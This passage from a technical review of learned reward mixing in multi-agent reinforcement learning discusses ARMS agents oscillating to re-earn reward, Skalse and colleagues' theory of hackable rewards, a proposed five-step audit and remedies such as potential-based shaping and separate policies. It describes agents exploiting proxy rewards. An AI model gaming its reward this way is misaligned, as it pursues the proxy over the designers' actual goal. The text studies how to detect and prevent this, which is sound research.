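| MAPPO, 32 agents | 0.005 | 0.116 |

At 0.002 goals per step, 16 agents reach about one goal every two episodes of 256 steps, compared with about eight per episode at 0.031. Abboud and Gal attribute the failure to feedback between the policy and the reward. Agents that block each other early in training produce nearly identical segments, so the reward network never learns to value alternatives, and the agents settle further into the same pattern. More exploration gives the network more varied segments.

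This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. Each figure comes from one trained policy, the median run by accumulated reward, and the results at high exploration varied widely between test episodes. The eight-agent MAPPO team barely improved. Abboud and Gal report goals per step only for ARMS, so the baselines may have oscillated too. An agent could earn the original reward repeatedly for the same cell, which gave it an incentive to oscillate.

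On 50 new maps, the high-exploration ARMS teams did collide less. With 16 agents and IPPO, they averaged 1.96 collisions per step, compared with 2.96 with potential-based shaping and 2.88 without shaping. But in another of the paper's examples, the learned reward was higher in total along a longer route to a goal (0.22) than along a short one (0.20), although the caption presents these totals as evidence that shorter paths earn more.

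### When agents can't exploit a proxy reward

ARMS is designed to keep trajectories in exactly the original order. A designer might accept a weaker guarantee, such as a combined reward that ranks some unequal policies as equal but never ranks a worse policy above a better one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two rewards hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Otherwise the pair is unhackable, and raising the return on one reward can never lower the return on the other.

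Their example is a robot that can clean any selection of three rooms. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a simplified reward of 1 per room is unhackable, because any two rooms are worth more than any one. If the last room is worth 3 instead, the simplified reward is still higher for cleaning the other two, although together they are worth only 2.5. A mixer that flattens large rewards, like the square root in the second section, can produce the same wrong ranking.

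Skalse and colleagues prove that this weaker standard hardly helps. If agents may use any policy, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies the same way or one of them rates all policies equally.

The argument is simplest if a policy can choose at random, at the start of an episode, which of two policies to follow throughout it. Suppose one policy is best under both rewards and another is worst under both. A mixture plays the best policy with probability p and the worst otherwise, so as p goes from 0 to 1, its return covers the full range for each reward. Now suppose some other policy has the same extrinsic return as the p = 0.6 mixture but the same combined return as the p = 0.4 mixture. It beats the p = 0.5 mixture on the extrinsic reward and loses to it on the combined reward, so the pair of rewards is hackable. The pair is unhackable only if every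 policy matches the same p on both rewards, and then both rewards rank all policies the same way.

Considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't remove the problem, because even those vary enough for the theorem to apply. But for any finite set of policies with some variety in behaviour, there is a useful reward that ranks the policies differently without reversing any pair.

By this definition, almost every combined reward is hackable, including a weighted sum with a small novelty bonus. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition may be too strict, because it counts a reversal even if training would never find the policies involved, and because hackable rewards often cause no trouble. They suggest ignoring reversals where the true returns differ by less than a chosen amount. Their theorem covers single agents in finite environments, not decentralised teams. Still, they cite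 experiments by Pan and colleagues in which agents exploited hand-made proxy rewards in five of nine settings, sometimes after the proxy and true returns had risen together for a long time.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a test that is easier to apply. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, and hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than that base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues. For a reward mixer, the natural base policy is a team trained on r_ex alone with the same amount of compute. If that team never succeeds, almost any mixer would pass the test, so in that case a team trained on a tuned weighted sum is a better base policy.

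### An audit, from the cheapest check to the most expensive

The five checks below are based on ideas from these papers and on the failures described above. The sequence is a proposal, not an established protocol.

The designer should first log each agent's extrinsic and combined returns separately throughout training. If the combined return rises while the extrinsic return falls, that is a clear warning that the agents' objective has shifted. In *Individual Reward Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated football team only on individual rewards for passing, shooting, possession and position. The team's average number of goals rose at first but fell after about 15 million steps, as the players found better ways to earn the individual rewards.

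The designer can also use the logs to count reversals, which are pairs of policies where the one with the clearly lower extrinsic return has the higher combined return. Twenty saved policies give 190 pairs to compare. This check misses policies that training hasn't found yet. It also can't reveal a flaw in the extrinsic reward, as ARMS showed, so the designer needs to log a direct measure of the goal, such as deliveries or wins, and the average episode length.

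Next, the designer can test how r_total responds to r_ex by raising r_ex slightly at each recorded step, holding the mixer's other inputs fixed, and checking whether r_total falls. Rare events need a separate test, such as setting r_ex to the reward for a win on a sample of ordinary steps. These tests don't cover states that the team never visited. A constant offset doesn't change the slope, so the designer should also record r_total when both rewards are zero.

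Potential-based shaping can make a harmless reward look strange in a plot. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, remove the shaping before plotting. They train a potential function that makes the reward as sparse or as smooth as possible without changing how it ranks policies. In small grid worlds, this recovered a simple goal reward they had disguised with distance-based or random shaping. Rewards learned from demonstrations or preferences stayed noisy, which suggests the noise reflected real errors. The cleaned plot no longer shows how the shaping affects learning speed.

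A reward distance condenses the comparison into one number. The EPIC distance (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) removes potential-based shaping from both rewards and then measures their correlation ρ over a chosen set of transitions:

distance = √[(1 − ρ)/2]

The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling, about 0.22 for a correlation of 0.9, and 1 for exact opposites. STARC, a later family of distances, also accounts for the environment's transitions, so the distance can put an upper bound on how much return an agent might lose. Jenner and Gleave note that such comparisons require a known true reward, which designers of learned rewards usually lack. Reward mixing is an exception because r_ex is available at every step.

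Distances between reward functions can miss some of the failures above. Adding a constant doesn't change correlation, so over ordinary steps the EPIC distance between r_ex and r_ex + 0.1 is zero, even though the offset can make stalling worthwhile. Including a final state where the offset stops would make the distance nonzero. An average over transitions can also be small despite a serious error on a rare transition. Even a useful novelty bonus produces some distance, so the distance is most informative when the designer tracks it over training or compares several mixers.

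The fourth check is to freeze the mixer and train new agents on it. If they learn the task, the frozen reward contains enough information to teach it. A failure is harder to interpret. Jenner and Gleave warn that training a policy to test a reward takes a lot of computation and doesn't show whether the reward or the training procedure was at fault. New agents may also fail because the mixer has adapted to experienced agents or because its novelty bonus has faded. A second version of the check, which starts from a team that is already good at the task, can help. If the team's extrinsic return falls as it keeps training on the frozen mixer, the mixer is pulling agents away from good behaviour. Even this version can miss a problem that only a stronger learner would find.

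The last check is for private incentives. The designer freezes the mixer and all policies except one, trains that agent on its own combined reward, and compares the agent's combined return and the team's return before and after training. In the scouting example, an agent that starts from the good outcome would raise its combined reward from 10 to 11 and lower the team's reward from 10 to 6. A team with several roles needs at least one run per role. The check misses changes that raise an agent's combined reward only if two agents make them together, and a run can also miss a change that one agent could make alone.

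### The case for relying on the outer loop

A supporter of learned mixing can reply that these fears are exaggerated. In Du and colleagues' LIIR, for example, the outer loop changes the learned reward only to raise the team's extrinsic return, so it should correct a harmful reward. The team also stops using the reward once training ends, so a strange reward doesn't matter if the final policies are good.

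The argument has some force, because an outer loop does not reward the mixer for inflating its own output, and the designer uses the final policies. But the correction works only if the harm appears in the extrinsic return soon enough for the outer loop to detect it.

One task in the study by Wang and colleagues shows how that can fail. Four agents must find two landmarks, and a landmark counts only if at least two agents detect it together. Each discovery earns the team a reward of 10. An individual reward based on distance draws agents to undiscovered landmarks, which helps them find one. They then face a sudden penalty for being far from the other, which discourages them from completing the discovery, and they get stuck. Most methods that used the individual reward never found more than one landmark.

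That experiment had no outer loop, but a short-sighted one would strengthen the distance reward early in training, because the reward raises extrinsic return at that stage. By the time the reward causes the stalemate, the agents rarely find the other landmark, so the outer loop would have almost no extrinsic signal to learn from. An outer loop that scores whole training runs, like Ziki's, could detect the problem but would need much more computation.

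Discarding the reward after training doesn't undo what the agents have learned from it. Böhmer and colleagues had four agents hunt in a grid where prey on a mountain was worth 10 and prey in a valley was worth 5. Agents with a novelty bonus learned faster than agents without one, but they never settled on the best policy. They also fell short in test episodes, over eight random seeds. The bonus was active throughout training, so the experiment doesn't show whether further training on r_ex alone would have corrected the policies. If agents keep learning after deployment, the reward continues to shape their behavior.

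### Remedies and what they cost

Some remedies restrict the combined reward, while others limit which policies learn from it or for how long.

| Remedy | Benefit | Main cost or weakness | Evidence from teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make r_total increase with r_ex | No reversals on single steps | Whole episodes can still change order | For value mixers only |
| Bound the intrinsic part | Limits the possible loss | Weak incentive when success is rare | Small weights are common, but the limit itself is untested |
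| Use potential form | Keeps the best policies and equilibria | Keeps bad equilibria too | Several experiments |
| Finish on r_ex alone | Ends the distorting incentive | Agents may forget skills or stay stuck | Mixed results |
| Keep separate policies | Task policies learn from r_ex | More computing and less stable training | Good results in two studies |

Requiring r_total to increase with r_ex adds little overhead and is easy to check, so a designer has little reason to omit this constraint. It does not prevent a constant offset, which the designer has to remove separately.

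A bound has to limit how far r_total differs from r_ex. Limiting the size of the learned reward isn't enough. ARMS kept each step's reward between −0.1 and 0.1, which Abboud and Gal say greatly improved its results, but its agents still oscillated. As the second section showed, a bound also protects a team less than it protects a single agent when intrinsic rewards are private.

Potential-based rewards have the most varied record in teams. *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used an image-and-text model to score how well a picture of a football match fits an instruction such as cooperative attacking play. The team trained with this score as the potential won more matches and played in a style closer to human common sense. An exact potential-based term doesn't change which policies are optimal,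 so the change in style probably comes from which good policy the team learned. *MARS-RA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a similar model to judge which of two robots was contributing more, and turned the judgements into potentials for teams of two to four robots. It beat strong baselines.

Small implementation choices can break the guarantee. Ritz, Phan and colleagues (2020), in *SAT-MARL*, trained up to eight agents in a simulated factory, using changes in a potential as the whole reward. Most of their runs used a discount of 1 in the shaping formula and 0.95 in the learning algorithm. This mismatch breaks the guarantee, as they acknowledge, though they found it had little practical effect. Their design also shows a limit of the approach, because exact shaping favours no policy over another. A potential can therefore guide agents towards a task reward but can't replace it.

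Finishing training on the extrinsic reward alone is the easiest way to limit the shift. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) lowers the weight of its shaping reward from 1 to 0 over 15 million steps, so that the final policies train on the true sparse reward. Wang and colleagues tested an abrupt switch from individual rewards to the team reward. In a pursuit task with five agents, the team gradually forgot what it had learned. In the landmark task, and in another where the individual reward penalised collisions that success required, the team never learned a useful policy. In football, the switch came after 20 million of 50 million steps, and the team then scored more goals. It could already score before the switch, so the team reward had successes to reinforce. A designer who plans to finish this way should first check that the agents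 succeed often enough to learn from r_ex.

With separate policies, there is no need to choose when to switch. In one single-agent test of the two-policy method by Schäfer and colleagues, the exploring policy trained on novelty alone and never earned high returns, but the task policy still learned to reach the goal in their grid environment. The same arrangement did worse in their hallway environment, where the two policies behaved too differently. Penalizing the difference between them made the results more stable.

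Böhmer and colleagues tried the separation in their hunting task, giving the novelty bonus only to a central agent that sees the true state. At the start of each episode, a coin toss decided whether the central agent or the decentralised team would act. The team also has to act during training, because otherwise one unusual decision could take it into a situation missing from its training data. In tests, the decentralised agents learned faster than those that received the bonus directly, and found the best policy.

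IRAT, a method proposed by Wang and colleagues, gives each agent two policies. An individual policy acts in the environment and learns from the individual reward, while a team policy learns from the same experience using the team reward. Early in training, a penalty keeps the team policy close to the individual one so that the team policy picks up basic skills. That penalty then fades, and another pulls the individual policy towards the team policy so that exploration concentrates on behaviour that helps the team.

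IRAT earned the highest team reward in the pursuit task, the landmark task and the task with the collision penalty. In football, it reached six goals per game within 5 million steps, while every other method needed at least 20 million. Training on the team reward alone eventually caught up with IRAT, but training on the sum of the two rewards ended below both. This is direct evidence that summing the rewards can leave a team performing worse even after long training. The football results come from four seeds, and the individual rewards were designed by hand.

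None of these experiments used a learned mixer, but the same separation should work with one. The exploring policies would train on r_total and the task policies on r_ex, while the outer loop would adjust the mixer to raise the task policies' return. A bad mixer could still waste experience, but the task policies would never train on its output. The designer would have to train a second set of policies and, as with EIPO, keep the two sets similar.
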